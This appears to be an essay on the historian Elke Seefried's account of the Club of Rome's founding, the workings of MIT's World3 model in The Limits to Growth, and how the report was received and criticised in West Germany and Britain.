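# Elke Seefried on the Club of Rome and The Limits to Growth

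## Elke Seefried, futures research and the founding of the Club of Rome

Elke Seefried is a German historian of futures research, the field that since the 1950s has tried to study, forecast and shape the medium-term and long-term future. Much of Seefried's work concerns *The Limits to Growth*, a report that a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 1972 for the Club of Rome, then a small private circle of industrialists, scientists and officials. Using a computer model of the world, the group concluded that if population, industry, pollution, food production and resource depletion kept growing as before, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years. The book became an international bestseller and started a dispute about whether economic growth could or should continue. Seefried's work explains how the club came to commission the report, why the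 model persuaded some readers and angered others, and how the dispute affected futures research.

Seefried first set out this explanation in *Towards The Limits to Growth?* (2011), an article in the Bulletin of the German Historical Institute London that compares the report's reception in West Germany and Britain. A 2013 article dealt with the hope of steering the future and the advice futures researchers gave to governments. Seefried's main work is *Zukünfte* ("Futures", 2015), a history of the whole field from its wartime roots to the late 1970s. It was written as a habilitation thesis, the second dissertation by which German scholars qualify for a professorship. *Rethinking Progress*, an article on the origins of the modern idea of sustainability, also appeared in 2015. In 2019 Seefried and the historian Patrick Kupper published *A Computer's Vision of Doomsday*, a chapter on the report.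 *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, a revised and expanded English edition of *Zukünfte*, appeared in 2024.

Throughout these works, Seefried argues that people's intellectual background and their social and political setting shape the knowledge they produce about the future. The idea goes back to Ludwik Fleck, an immunologist who in the 1930s coined the term "thought style" for the shared assumptions through which a group of researchers sees its subject. Seefried also draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described a scientific field as a place where groups fight over prestige and money. On this approach, explaining a forecast requires knowing who made it, where they had trained and what they wanted from it.

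Seefried therefore asks why a forecast looked credible at the time, and to whom, rather than whether the forecasts of 1972 came true. A forecast can move people to act, and so help to bring about or prevent what it predicts; the MIT group wanted its forecasts to have this effect. Science also changes the future faster than scientists can predict it. These reasons justify treating the two questions separately, but they don't quite show that asking about accuracy is pointless, since one can still check a model's assumptions against what happened later.

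### The futures field of the 1960s

Futures research used tools developed during the Cold War. After 1945 American governments turned to think tanks, above all the RAND Corporation, for help with military strategy. Researchers there developed computer simulations, written scenarios and systematic polls of experts. Many of these tools drew on cybernetics, the science of control and communication in systems, whether machines, living things or societies. Cybernetics appealed to planners because, if a society is a system in the same sense as a machine, someone who understands how information flows through it can hope to steer it.

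In 1967 Olaf Helmer, a German-born mathematician at RAND, wrote that people no longer saw the future as unique and inevitable, but as "a multitude of possible futures" whose probabilities they could estimate and to some extent manipulate. This is why "futures research" uses the plural. People also worried that technology was changing so fast that the past no longer offered much guidance, and they took this as a reason to plan. Still, Seefried finds that trust in prediction and steering prevailed until the end of the 1960s.

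The people in the field had less in common than their shared vocabulary suggests. Using Fleck's term, Seefried distinguishes three thought styles. The French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel and the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker represent the normative style. They asked what a good future would be and which possible futures came close to it. Helmer and Herman Kahn, also of RAND, represent the empirical-positivist style. They relied on trends, expert opinion and simulation, and had a good deal of faith in the results. Robert Jungk, a writer and peace campaigner, and the political scientist Ossip Flechtheim represent the critical-emancipatory style. They thought the future was too important to leave to experts. Jungk later devised "future workshops", in which people affected by a decision took part in the planning.

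These are ideal types, and people could cross between them, but they help predict quarrels. One broke out in 1967, when Jungk was preparing a conference in Oslo for Mankind 2000, a network that joined futures research to the peace movement. Erich Jantsch, an Austrian who had studied astrophysics and now worked on forecasting at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), agreed to come and then withdrew. "Your world is not my world", he wrote to Jungk. Jantsch wanted a scientific meeting on a well-defined subject, would have nothing to do with "so-called 'peace' movements" and saw no merit in bringing "some Russian" to Oslo. A year later he was among the founders of the Club of Rome.

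### Criticism of growth before 1972

Hardly anyone in the field had yet questioned economic growth. The doubts came mostly from economists with very different political views.

John Kenneth Galbraith, an American left-liberal, complained in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that private wealth was growing alongside public poverty. In the 1960s he popularized an older term, "quality of life", which covers the social and environmental conditions of happiness as well as the quantity of goods. President Lyndon Johnson used it in his "Great Society" speech of 1964, which Galbraith helped to shape. Galbraith thought measurement was part of the problem. Governments can count national product and unemployment, but nobody can say for certain how much clean air people enjoy, so many will prefer "measurable progress toward the wrong goals".

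Kenneth Boulding, another left-liberal economist, contrasted two economies in a 1966 essay. A "cowboy economy" uses up raw materials as though there were always more over the horizon, while in a "spaceman economy" the earth is a single ship with limited stores and people must live on what they can renew. (The British economist Barbara Ward had probably coined "spaceship earth" the year before.) In *The Costs of Economic Growth* (1967), the British economist Edward Mishan argued from a conservative position that the fixation on growth was eroding values, dissolving organic social ties and polluting the environment. Barry Commoner, an American eco-socialist, blamed pollution on the structure of capitalist growth in *The Closing Circle* (1971).

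Mishan and Commoner agreed that growth did harm, but on very little else. Of the four, Boulding had the most to offer futures researchers. He pictured the earth as a spaceship, a closed system in which everything circulates, and anyone trained in cybernetics could readily adopt that image. A spaceship also has someone at the controls. Seefried uses this affinity to explain what the later English edition calls the environmental turn, the shift of futures research around 1970 toward ecology and doubts about growth.

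The timing fits, since neither ecology nor economic growth was debated at the Oslo conference in 1967 or at the next large meeting, in Kyoto in 1970, but both were central in Bucharest in September 1972. A West German futures journal had devoted almost all of its November 1971 issue to the destruction of the environment. But affinity alone cannot explain why the shift came when it did, because Boulding's essay was by then several years old. Seefried therefore also points to the anti-capitalism of the student movement, gloomy press coverage, and a loss of confidence among the planners themselves.

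### From the OECD to the Club of Rome

That loss of confidence began in circles around the OECD in Paris, even though the OECD existed to promote growth. In 1965 the organisation, which brought together the Western industrial countries, published a study that found the United States far ahead of Western Europe in space technology, aircraft and electrical engineering. Public alarm about this "technological gap" followed. Alexander King, a Scottish chemist who directed the OECD's scientific affairs, concluded that governments had to learn to foresee which technologies would matter. His department sent Jantsch to thirteen Western countries, where he spoke with some 250 people in companies, ministries, armed forces and research institutes. Jantsch's report, *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* (1967), became a standard work. Seefried sees it as a manual of social engineering, full of techniques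 for managers who plan from above.

The other founder, Aurelio Peccei (1908–1984), came from business. He opposed Italian fascism and was arrested in 1944. He then built up Fiat's operations in Argentina, and from the late 1950s ran Italconsult, a consultancy for development projects. By the mid-1960s he was also managing director of Olivetti and knew the American vice-president Hubert Humphrey and Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet official for science and technology in Moscow. In a speech in Buenos Aires in 1965, Peccei warned that the world was changing faster than its institutions. A copy reached King, and the two men met in Paris. Seefried reports that they later recalled meeting in 1967, but *History of the Club of Rome*, the Club's authorised version by Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, dates the meeting to 1966.

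In April 1968 Peccei and King invited some thirty European scientists, planners and businessmen to the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome. The foundation of the Agnelli family, which controlled Fiat, paid for the meeting. In the main paper, Jantsch argued that uncontrolled growth had made human society an unstable system and that nothing in the system would correct this automatically: "the cybernetic element in the evolution of our planet is man himself". Jantsch proposed an international planning board, with members appointed by governments and sponsors.

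The meeting went badly. Peccei and King remembered that the paper was too dense and that people argued over what "system" meant. Seefried suspects a deeper cause, that some guests did not share the paper's view of the world. Six participants met afterwards in Peccei's home and founded the Club of Rome, but two of them, the Dutch diplomat Max Kohnstamm and the French banker Jean Saint-Geours, soon left because they thought global planning unrealistic. Their departure gives Seefried's suspicion some support, since it shows a dispute about what planners could achieve. It is harder to tell whether anyone in Rome also objected to the scheme's elitism.

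The programme took shape at a second conference, which King and Jantsch organised for the OECD at Bellagio in northern Italy. (Mbewe and colleagues date it to June 1968, Seefried to the autumn; Seefried worked in the OECD's archives and is the more reliable source.) About twenty specialists in forecasting and planning were invited, many from American think tanks and business schools. They came to discuss techniques but soon moved on to the state of the world. Their closing declaration held that social, economic, technological and political forces now interacted so closely that no single discipline could resolve the conflicts they produced. Planners therefore had to deal with whole systems, find out which values underlay their plans, and lay such values down explicitly. The participants also said that human values should come before technocratic aims, and that planning should happen at the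 lowest effective level so that people could take part. Seefried gives these assurances less weight than the demand that planners stipulate values, which she considers itself technocratic, and also utopian.

The Club described itself as informal, non-political and non-national. It limited itself to 100 members and admitted nobody who held political office. Existing members proposed new ones, and the executive committee decided whether to admit them. The members shared the conviction that mankind faced a "World Problématique", a set of problems so closely connected that, in the Club's words, "traditional institutions and policies are no longer able to cope".

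Seefried's analysis of this idea is the most original part of the chapter on the Club. Cyberneticists held that one must understand a whole system in order to steer it. Peccei and the others concluded that the whole system was the world. But the world had too many interactions for anyone to survey, which frightened the people who had hoped to control them. They then decided that only more systems analysis could help. In Seefried's phrase, systems analysis gave birth to its own object. The alarm of the early 1970s thus came out of the confidence of the 1960s, and the planners need not have lost faith in planning first.

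### An elite planning circle?

In her 2011 article, Seefried attributes to Peccei "a technocratic, Western-led, elite-centred, and perhaps authoritarian solution" to the world's problems. She cites his book *The Chasm Ahead* (1969), in which he called for a "humane world society" with "a new set of values" but did not make clear what "humane" meant. He also called for "world planning", mainly by the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. Her 2015 book adds further passages, including one from a talk in which Peccei spoke of "moulding community leaders and forward-looking elites".

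The terms "elite-centred" and "technocratic" are well supported, and the Club's membership rules alone are almost enough to justify them. "Western-led" needs more care, because Peccei's list of planners includes the Soviet Union. Peccei also wanted Gvishiani as an adviser to the Club, and was involved in the talks that led in 1972 to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where scientists from East and West worked together. Seefried reports all this and still holds that Peccei expected the West, above all the United States, to take the lead. Seefried is right to hedge the word "authoritarian", because the phrases from *The Chasm Ahead* show who was to do the planning but not how far anyone else could refuse it.

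Seefried also proposes an intellectual ancestry that I would be slower to accept in full, if "I" were the reader weighing it.

In his paper for Rome, Jantsch acknowledged a debt to the biologist Julian Huxley, who advocated eugenics and an "evolutionary humanism" that would order world society by scientific reason and drop the belief in human equality. Seefried thinks Peccei probably also drew on Huxley when he spoke of a "New Humanism". The only evidence for this is a similar vocabulary and global scope, and "humanism" was a common word.

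The Club's own historians, Mbewe and colleagues, write about its founding more warmly. They present Peccei as a visionary humanist whose experience of resistance and torture convinced him that humanity's future needed securing. They describe the early Club as an "invisible college" that kept no membership list so as to stay free of political pressure, though this cannot have been true for long, since lists of members survive from June 1970 onward. On the main point, their account conflicts with Seefried's less than the difference in tone suggests, because people with humane motives can belong to an elite circle. Anitra Thorhaug, a long-standing member, told the historians that the idea was "whispering into the ears of those in power", which is a fair description of such a circle.

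Recent research makes a more substantial correction. Schmelzer (2017), in *'Born in the corridors of the OECD'*, traced the Club to the OECD and its internal debates. Melsted, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *The limits to growth and development?*, object that this leaves out Peccei's decade of work in Latin America. In 1964 he headed the team that planned ADELA, an investment company through which firms from Europe, North America and Japan each invested up to 500,000 dollars in Latin American businesses. He gave the Buenos Aires speech at its official opening. The speech's lasting themes were the need for better forecasting and for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, which he feared would otherwise end in "a cataclysmic explosion". It hardly touched on overpopulation, scarce resources or pollution.

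Seefried treats ADELA mainly as a sign of Peccei's ties to American liberals. Melsted and colleagues show that it was a working model of development, and that the concern with poor countries predated the Club. By 1971 five of the Club's members were based in Latin America, while the Soviet bloc still had only one member in early 1974. Yet the same evidence supports Seefried's view of who was to lead. Peccei chose Latin America as the "test-bench" partly because it had "a cultural base homogeneous with the West", and put off sub-Saharan Africa and most of Asia to "a second period". Capital and expertise were to flow from the North. The Club had origins in both the OECD and Latin America. King and Jantsch brought the forecasting methods from Paris, and Peccei brought the agenda, the contacts and Fiat's money.

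None of this explains how the Club came to the idea of limits to growth, since Peccei and King had until then favoured growth. Seefried's texts differ on when the environment became a concern. Her 2011 article lists "the degradation of our ecosystem" among the problems that Peccei named in 1968, but her 2015 book states that ecology played no part in his writings between 1966 and 1969. Perhaps a phrase in a list did not yet amount to a theme. Seefried suggests that the theme came from the OECD, where officials had begun to study environmental protection and whose secretary-general, Thorkil Kristensen, had joined the circle by the summer of 1969. By 1970 Peccei's list of critical problems included "growing environmental pollution" alongside population growth. The Club still had no way to study all these problems together until Jay Forrester of MIT offered one at a meeting in Bern that June.

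## How the computer model of the world worked

Forrester's offer came when the Club's first plan was in trouble. In 1969 the Club had asked Hasan Ozbekhan, who ran the planning department of the System Development Corporation in the United States, to design a project called "The Predicament of Mankind". Ozbekhan wanted to collect data on a wide range of world problems, partly through surveys, then model how the problems affected one another and write reports for governments. People at Bern objected that the plan required major advances in systems analysis, so nobody could say when the work would end. Funding was probably the bigger problem. Eduard Pestel, a professor of mechanics at Hanover who belonged to the Club, was seeking a grant from the Volkswagen Foundation, which he also advised. He reported that the foundation had put off its decision and wanted changes to the method.

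Forrester could promise results sooner. He proposed using a method he had developed for companies and cities to model the whole world, and invited the Club's executive committee to a seminar at MIT. The Club accepted, and the foundation gave 775,000 marks. Peccei suggested that a second study could involve Ozbekhan more, but Ozbekhan was disappointed and left the Club.

Seefried calls this "a far-reaching decision" because it more or less confined the project to mathematical and quantitative modelling. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) presented the results in *The Limits to Growth*. Its foreword lists the alienation of youth, loss of faith in institutions and the rejection of traditional values among the problems that the project was to examine, but none of these became a variable in the model, which deals with population, food production, nonrenewable resources, industrial output and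 pollution.

### Two models of the world

Forrester was an electrical engineer who had worked on automatic control and early computers before he moved to MIT's management school in 1956. There, as Hayes (2012) recounts in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, he explained waves of hiring and layoffs as a kind of overshoot, in which managers reacted too late or too strongly to a change in sales. He called his method system dynamics. It simulates a system as a set of quantities that change one another through delays and feedback loops, in which a change comes back to strengthen or weaken itself.

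Forrester sketched a world model on the flight home from a Club meeting in 1970, had a working version within weeks, and published it in *World Dynamics* (1971). The thesis that the world was approaching "limits to growth" first appeared there. The model also included a figure for "quality of life", which he calculated from material living standards, food, crowding and pollution. Galbraith had popularized that term partly to draw attention to things that are hard to measure, so the figure illustrates Seefried's point well.

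Forrester continued his work independently, and his former student Dennis Meadows led the Club's project with a team of seventeen people from six countries. They refined Forrester's model into World3 and finished the book after eighteen months. Donella Meadows wrote most of the text, in plain language and without the model's equations. Meadows and colleagues argued that a written model has an advantage over a mental one because everyone can inspect its assumptions. But the full program did not come out until 1974, in a technical volume, so most readers in 1972 had to judge the model by its graphs.

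### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage in each period. Its doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. Around 1970 world population was growing by 2.1 percent a year, which doubles it in 33 years, and industrial output by 7 percent, which doubles it in ten. The book's best-known illustration is a water lily that doubles in size every day and covers a pond on the thirtieth day, so half the pond is still clear on the twenty-ninth.

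The same arithmetic applies to a stock of ore. Suppose a reserve would last *s* years at the present annual use *u*, so that it contains *su* tons. If use grows at a rate *r*, people will have consumed *u*(e^(rT) − 1)/*r* tons after *T* years. Setting this equal to *su* and solving for *T* gives the lifetime of the reserve:

T = ln(rs + 1) / r

The book's main example is chromium. Known reserves were about 775 million tons and annual use about 1.85 million, enough for some 420 years at constant use. But use was growing by 2.6 percent a year. With *s* = 420 and *r* = 0.026, *rs* + 1 is 11.92 and its natural logarithm is 2.478. Dividing by *r* gives a lifetime of about 95 years, as the book states. If reserves were five times as large, they would last 154 years, only about 60 years longer, because the lifetime depends on a logarithm.

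This calculation assumes that use keeps growing at the same rate until the reserves run out, although prices would rise long before that. The team therefore also ran a separate model with rising costs, better mining technology and substitution by other metals. In this model, chromium use rose, peaked and declined, and mining practically stopped after 125 years. Doubling the reserves extended this to 145 years.

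By then, however, many users had switched to other materials, so running out of chromium need not be a disaster. World3 combines all nonrenewable resources into one stock, which has no substitute. The modellers can represent substitution only by assuming a larger stock or a lower rate of use.

### Loops, delays and guesses

Hayes, an American science writer who translated the World3 program line by line, likens its diagram to the plan of an oil refinery, with tanks, pipes and valves. The tanks hold people, farmland, capital and so on. At each step the computer calculates

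new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

and then uses the new levels to work out the next flows. Of about 150 equations, 12 calculate levels and 21 calculate flows. Nearly all the rest carry information from one part of the model to another.

Two positive feedback loops, in which growth leads to more growth, drive the model. A larger population has more children, who later have children themselves. More industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, produces more output, part of which companies invest in still more capital. Negative feedback loops slow this growth as people die and machines wear out.

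The other relationships link these loops. Industry supplies farms with tractors and fertilizer, and food per person affects the death rate. Industry and farming cause pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests. As the richest ores run out, companies need more capital to extract the same amount of metal. Rising income reduces the number of children people want, but only after a generation or two.

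Such delays hide the danger. The team used the pesticide DDT as an example. If farmers had begun to reduce its use in 1970 and stopped altogether by 2000, the amount in fish would have kept rising for more than ten years and would not have returned to its 1970 level until 1995.

The team had much better evidence for some relationships than for others. It used figures on steel and copper to link income to resource use, and assumed that other countries would follow the American pattern. It had hardly any data on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so it guessed that ten times as much pollution would make almost no difference and a hundred times as much would make a large one. Meadows and colleagues defended such guesses by testing several curves. If the model's general behaviour stayed the same, they kept a cautious estimate, because they thought the structure of the loops mattered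 more than the exact numbers.

But the structure also involves choices. In World3, life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding. Hayes points out that modellers could add these effects or multiply them. If they multiply, a complete loss of health services would reduce life expectancy to zero. The team multiplied them and limited the result to between 20 and 80 years. Hayes counted more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values in the program, and found no statistical analysis of the errors in them.

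The simulation starts with figures for 1900 and broadly reproduces history up to 1970, with population rising from 1.6 to 3.5 billion. Seefried writes that the model "extrapolated data", which isn't quite right, because extrapolation extends each trend separately, whereas the trends in World3 affect one another and can turn down. The fit to the past is only a modest test of the model. Modellers can adjust so many numbers that they can match seventy years of fairly steady growth without much difficulty, and the world as a whole did not reach a limit in those years.

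### What happened in the runs

The standard run assumes no major change in the way the world has developed. The team gave it enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grew by 4 percent a year, for example, they would last only about 60 years by the formula above, and doubling the stock would add 16 more.

In the model run, industry has to put more and more capital into obtaining resources. Eventually it can no longer replace worn-out machines, and output falls. Farms and hospitals decline too because they depend on industrial goods. Population keeps rising for a while because of delays in the model, then falls as food and health care run short. The team called this pattern "overshoot and collapse".

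It then tried technical remedies, most of them starting in 1975.

| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, with twice the harvest per hectare | Pollution |
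| Pollution control and recycling as before, with perfect birth control instead of higher harvests | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution, before 2100 |

Meadows and colleagues attribute the repeated collapses mainly to delays. They compare the world to a car whose blindfolded driver relies on a passenger's instructions and so can drive safely only by going slowly.

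The team modeled each technological remedy as a single improvement, while industrial output kept doubling. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets two doublings, or 20 years of growth at 7 percent. Continuous improvement might offset more growth, and the Sussex group of British researchers later criticized the team for, among other things, neglecting technical progress.

The team's solution was "global equilibrium", a state in which people deliberately hold population and capital steady. Holding population steady alone did not prevent collapse in the model, because capital kept growing and used up the resources. Holding both steady prevented the collapse, although resources eventually ran short.

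The most successful run in the book combines limits on growth with recycling, pollution control, longer-lasting machines, soil conservation, more services and more investment in food. The average person then has an income of about $1,800, three times the world average of the time and half the American average, and lives almost 70 years. To get this result, the team set births equal to deaths from 1975 and investment equal to depreciation from 1990. In a less drastic version, couples want two children and have perfect birth control. Population then grows much larger before it levels off, and people have less of everything, though still more than the world average of around 1970.

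### Doubt about growth and faith in control

Seefried finds a tension in how the book presents its own method. The authors deny that their graphs are "exact predictions", yet write that a computer can trace the consequences of their assumptions "without error". They also have little faith in technical progress as a solution, but trust computer simulation and a worldwide programme of control.

The phrase "without error" is weaker evidence than it looks, because it refers to calculation, and a computer can calculate correctly from false assumptions. Seefried has better support where Meadows and colleagues write that, without major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". They also say that the information they already have is enough to produce "valid basic behavior modes".

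They compare this kind of knowledge to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, even without knowing exactly where it will land. But we can predict that the ball will fall because we know the law of gravity. Hayes observes that social and economic systems have no natural laws with the same predictive power, and concludes that World3 was "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument".

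Seefried's contrast on technology needs some qualification. Meadows and colleagues called themselves technologists, and their equilibrium depends on recycling, pollution control and contraception. They objected to relying on such measures while growth continued.

The faith in control is easier to see, because equilibrium would require someone to keep births and investment at the right level throughout the world, and to move capital into food production even where this was unprofitable. The authors called the rule on births an experimental device and admitted that the model could not show how to reach equilibrium. They were therefore more cautious than the Club, whose executive committee proposed a world forum and "joint long-term planning" in its commentary in the same volume. Yet their equilibrium makes sense as a goal only if control on this scale is possible, and World3 cannot be used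 to test that because it contains no political institutions.

### Should one check the forecasts?

Seefried leaves accuracy aside for two reasons: forecasts change what people do, and new knowledge makes the future harder to predict.

Some popular checks are unfair because they treat the book's calculations as forecasts. A French commentary that shares the book's title, *The limits to growth*, objects to the claim, often heard in France, that the Club predicted oil would run out in 2000. The book contains only a table of how long oil would last under different assumptions. Known reserves would last 31 years at constant use and 20 years if use grows. With growing use and reserves five times as large, oil would last 50 years.

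Seefried's first reason is a good argument against judging a single forecast by its outcome, because if no collapse comes, the warning may have worked or it may have been wrong. But the team published several runs with different human responses, so one can ask which of them the world has followed. In *The Limits to Growth model*, Herrington (2022) compared real-world data with four scenarios from the latest version of World3. The data came closest to two scenarios, one in which resources are plentiful and pollution causes a collapse, and one in which rapid technical progress makes the decline milder. The data fitted least well with the scenario in which people deliberately stabilize the world, though the differences were often still small. This suggests that the warning had not led people to do what the team wanted, so its influence is not a good reason to leave the forecasts unchecked.

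Seefried's second reason is stronger. The two scenarios closest to the data differ in how much they assume technology can achieve, and they diverge mainly after 2020, so the comparison could not yet show which was right. New knowledge may still change the outcome. That is a reason to expect errors in a forecast, but the only way to find out how large they are is to compare the forecast with the data.

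The comparison and the model's record are both limited tests of the 1972 book. Herrington notes that the authors recalibrated World3 in 1992, when they already knew what had happened in the first two decades. Hayes calls the changes in the 1992 and 2004 editions subtle and reports that the authors repeated their original conclusions. He also mentions a study by Graham Turner that found a close match with data for 1970–2000.

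A good match over these years mostly confirms that growth continued, which few people would dispute. The collapse is the controversial part, and Meadows and colleagues said the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends. Readers in 1972 also had none of the later data, which is a stronger reason than either of Seefried's for leaving accuracy aside when explaining why the book persuaded them.

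## Who accepted the report and who rejected it in West Germany and Britain

Accounts differ on how many copies *The Limits to Growth* sold. Dennis Meadows counted two and a half million by the autumn of 1973. Seefried gives a total of 12 million, another historian gives 10 million, and some people quote 30 million. The later totals cover more years, so they need not contradict Meadows, but his figure is the relevant one for the debate of 1972 and 1973. In the eighteen months to autumn 1973, the book was the subject of at least twenty television programmes and fifty conferences.

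The Club worked hard for this attention. It launched the book in Washington on 2 March 1972, before an audience that included a member of President Nixon's cabinet, a senior United Nations official and the president of the drug company Merck. According to Seefried, about 5,000 "key persons" and 500 foreign leaders, ministers and ambassadors received unsolicited copies. Meadows then went on lecture tours, many of them in Europe. Eight days after the launch, Robert Gillette wrote in *Science* of a "hard sell for a computer view of doomsday".

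In an undated online essay, Ben Purvis, a researcher who works with system dynamics, describes the first response to the book as largely negative. His examples are economists, including several at Columbia University who dismissed it in the *New York Times* with the programmers' maxim "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Seefried finds much more agreement because she also looks at futures researchers, planners, Protestant intellectuals and party politicians. Publicity can explain why people heard of the book, but not why they agreed with it. Seefried attributes their agreement to trust in computers and planning, and to doubts about growth that many people already had, though some readers held only one of these attitudes.

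### Trust in computers and planning

The Club's executive committee, which had commissioned the report, called it "a bold step" but complained that the model had few variables, left out human values and regional differences, and gave too little weight to science and technology. Seefried thinks the committee was already answering early critics. Despite its doubts, the committee called for global planning.

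Karl Steinbuch, a professor of communications technology, had been a technological optimist, but in June 1972 he told the weekly *Die Zeit* that growth had hit "an insuperable limit". Heinz Hermann Koelle, who chaired a futures institute in Berlin, thought the model too crude and its assumptions too pessimistic, and objected that it hardly allowed for people's ability to learn. He still praised it as a "giant step" in the simulation of complex systems. Even Jungk, who did not want to leave the future to experts, called such simulations a "breakthrough". These men support Seefried's point well, because they admired the method despite their doubts about this particular model.

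Alan Cottrell, chief scientific adviser to Edward Heath's Conservative government in Britain, is a weaker example. In July 1971 he wrote to colleagues that Forrester's approach was "the most important development of its kind since Keynes' General Theory", and two months later he invited Meadows to a discussion in London. His letter was about *World Dynamics*, though, and he wrote it eight months before the report came out. It shows that the method attracted a senior British official, but not that he accepted the MIT team's conclusions about growth.

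In Bonn, the education and science ministry invited the Club's executive committee to talks in April 1972, when the German edition appeared, and arranged a reception with the federal president. A ministry official wrote that science had only recently become able to calculate such complex relationships "exactly", if in simplified form. Seefried suspects that disappointment contributed to this enthusiasm. The government's own attempts to plan across ministries were running into trouble, and the model seemed to make complexity manageable.

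### Doubts about growth on the right and the left

The report gave scientific support to people who already doubted growth. The most radical of them were Edward Goldsmith, founder of the British journal *The Ecologist*, and his colleagues. Goldsmith read Forrester's book and travelled to the United States to discuss it with Meadows's team. In January 1972, two months before the report appeared, he and his colleagues published *A Blueprint for Survival*, presenting themselves as a "national movement" that complemented the Club's work. They predicted that society would break down unless it changed course, and proposed small, self-sufficient communities that recycled materials, under a government strong enough to control population. Julian Huxley and other scientists signed an attached appeal for a "Movement for Survival". The People Party, a forerunner of the British Green Party, emerged from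 this movement.

Herbert Gruhl, a member of the West German parliament for the conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU), reached similar conclusions. In a 1975 book he argued that a strong state, if necessary a dictatorship, must limit births and consumption. He later left the CDU and helped found the West German Greens. The physicist Dennis Gabor, a member of the Club, also wanted population controls, and drastic limits on strikes to keep wages from rising. Meadows and colleagues had not explained who would enforce their equilibrium, and Goldsmith and Gruhl gave an authoritarian answer.

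Most sympathetic readers wanted something milder, which came to be called "qualitative growth". This meant judging growth by its social and ecological results as well as by the quantity of goods produced. King argued that jobs depended on industry, so the immediate problem was "not to stop growth as such, but to change its nature". He favoured cleaner technology, renewable energy and a better measure than gross national product, which counts shorter working hours as a loss even when people benefit from them.

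Richard von Weizsäcker, who worked on the CDU's basic programme, told the party's 1972 congress that growth was "not an absolute value, but a dependent variable". E. F. Schumacher, a British economist of German origin, used the report in *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) to support his case for decentralised, ecologically careful "intermediate technology", although he disliked how heavily it relied on computers. The Protestant philosopher Georg Picht, who joined the Club, went further than the CDU and called on people to give up some of their desires.

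Seefried counts advocates of qualitative growth as essentially supporting the report, which seems generous. They accepted the warning, but the MIT team's remedy was to hold industrial capital steady, and neither King nor the CDU wanted that. Seefried observes that the CDU could use the phrase to absorb criticism of growth without giving up the market economy, on which it based its claim to credit for the "economic miracle" of the 1950s. By 1973 even Gottfried Bombach, an economist who had attacked the book, was calling for a theory of qualitative growth that would include the social costs of pollution in national product. Because the Club, the CDU and a leading critic could all favor qualitative growth, their support for it is poor evidence that any of them believed the model.

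On the left, Jungk complained that the MIT team had relied on the computer as an almost infallible "oracle" and neglected human imagination. He still took the book as support for replacing "profit-oriented mass production" with an economy that served health, justice and contentment. Flechtheim objected that the model left out social and political factors, and hoped for a "liberal socialist world democracy". Both men later influenced the protest movements of the 1970s, which spread their criticism of growth to people who had little to do with futures research.

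Erhard Eppler, the minister for development aid and a member of the Social Democratic Party (SPD), was the report's most important convert in government. In April 1972 he told a congress of the metalworkers' union that modern science had now recognised the limits of economic and population growth. His answer was "quality of life", which he refused to define precisely but linked to freedom, solidarity and a share in nature and culture. The union's deputy chairman, who was more cautious, called zero growth "dangerous" because it would cause unemployment, and preferred qualitative growth with better public services.

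Willy Brandt, the SPD chancellor, also kept his distance from the Club. In June 1972 he said that the slogan of zero growth was a mockery of people living in poverty, and that he did not expect technocratic management of the world to succeed. But he agreed that purely quantitative growth did harm, and he wanted to restructure growth. His party put "a better quality of life" into the title of its 1972 election manifesto. Seefried argues that the phrase appealed to the SPD partly because the party had recently had trouble with planning. The phrase let it keep the idea of planning without the "cold" technocratic character.

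The British Labour Party had no comparable debate. It was preoccupied with strikes and the fear of unemployment, and only small socialist groups questioned growth on ecological grounds. Even they rejected the Club of Rome as a "technocratic elite". The Liberals were more receptive and promised "controlled economic growth" in their manifesto of February 1974, but they were a small party.

### The objections and the replies

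The most influential criticism came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex. Christopher Freeman, an economist who had studied the technological gap for the OECD, led the group, which included Marie Jahoda, an Austrian-born social psychologist, and Hugh Cole, a young physicist. Their book *Thinking About the Future* appeared in 1973. Cole rebuilt the computer model and found that slight changes to the data produced entirely different scenarios. The group accused the MIT team of "computer fetishism", meaning that it treated a model as more valid than the assumptions people had put into it.

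Meadows and the Club replied that the runs were scenarios, not predictions. King called this "prophylactic futurology", a description of what would happen if policies and attitudes stayed the same. This answers the charge that the team claimed to know the future, but not Cole's finding that exact numbers mattered. The team had defended its guesses by saying that they hardly did. How much Cole's finding weakens that defence depends on whether his altered figures were as plausible as the originals. Meadows later recalled giving the group extensive material at a workshop in Brighton but having no chance to reply in its book.

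Freeman summed up another objection in the phrase "Malthus with a Computer". The English economist Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply, but he underestimated technical progress. Freeman thought the MIT team had repeated this mistake. Malthus's error does not refute the team's forecast, but the team still had to explain why technology would not help this time. Its model runs with technical remedies were only a partial answer, because each remedy was a one-off improvement.

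Economists objected that the team had neglected prices, which rise when a raw material becomes scarce, encouraging people to use less of it or replace it. Wilfred Beckerman, who sat on Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, called the book "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense". Purvis reports that he devoted his inaugural lecture at University College London to attacking it. Bombach saw no alternative to the market and new technology. He added that only rapid growth after the war had made West Germans prosperous and their politics stable.

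Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker defended the report on this point, arguing that every raw material will run out one day if use keeps growing exponentially. That is true, but the economists claimed that rising prices would stop use from growing exponentially. Pollution is a harder case for them. A mine owner can charge more as the ore runs out, but nobody owns the air, so a factory can pollute it for nothing unless a government intervenes. Bombach conceded part of this by proposing to include the costs of pollution in national product.

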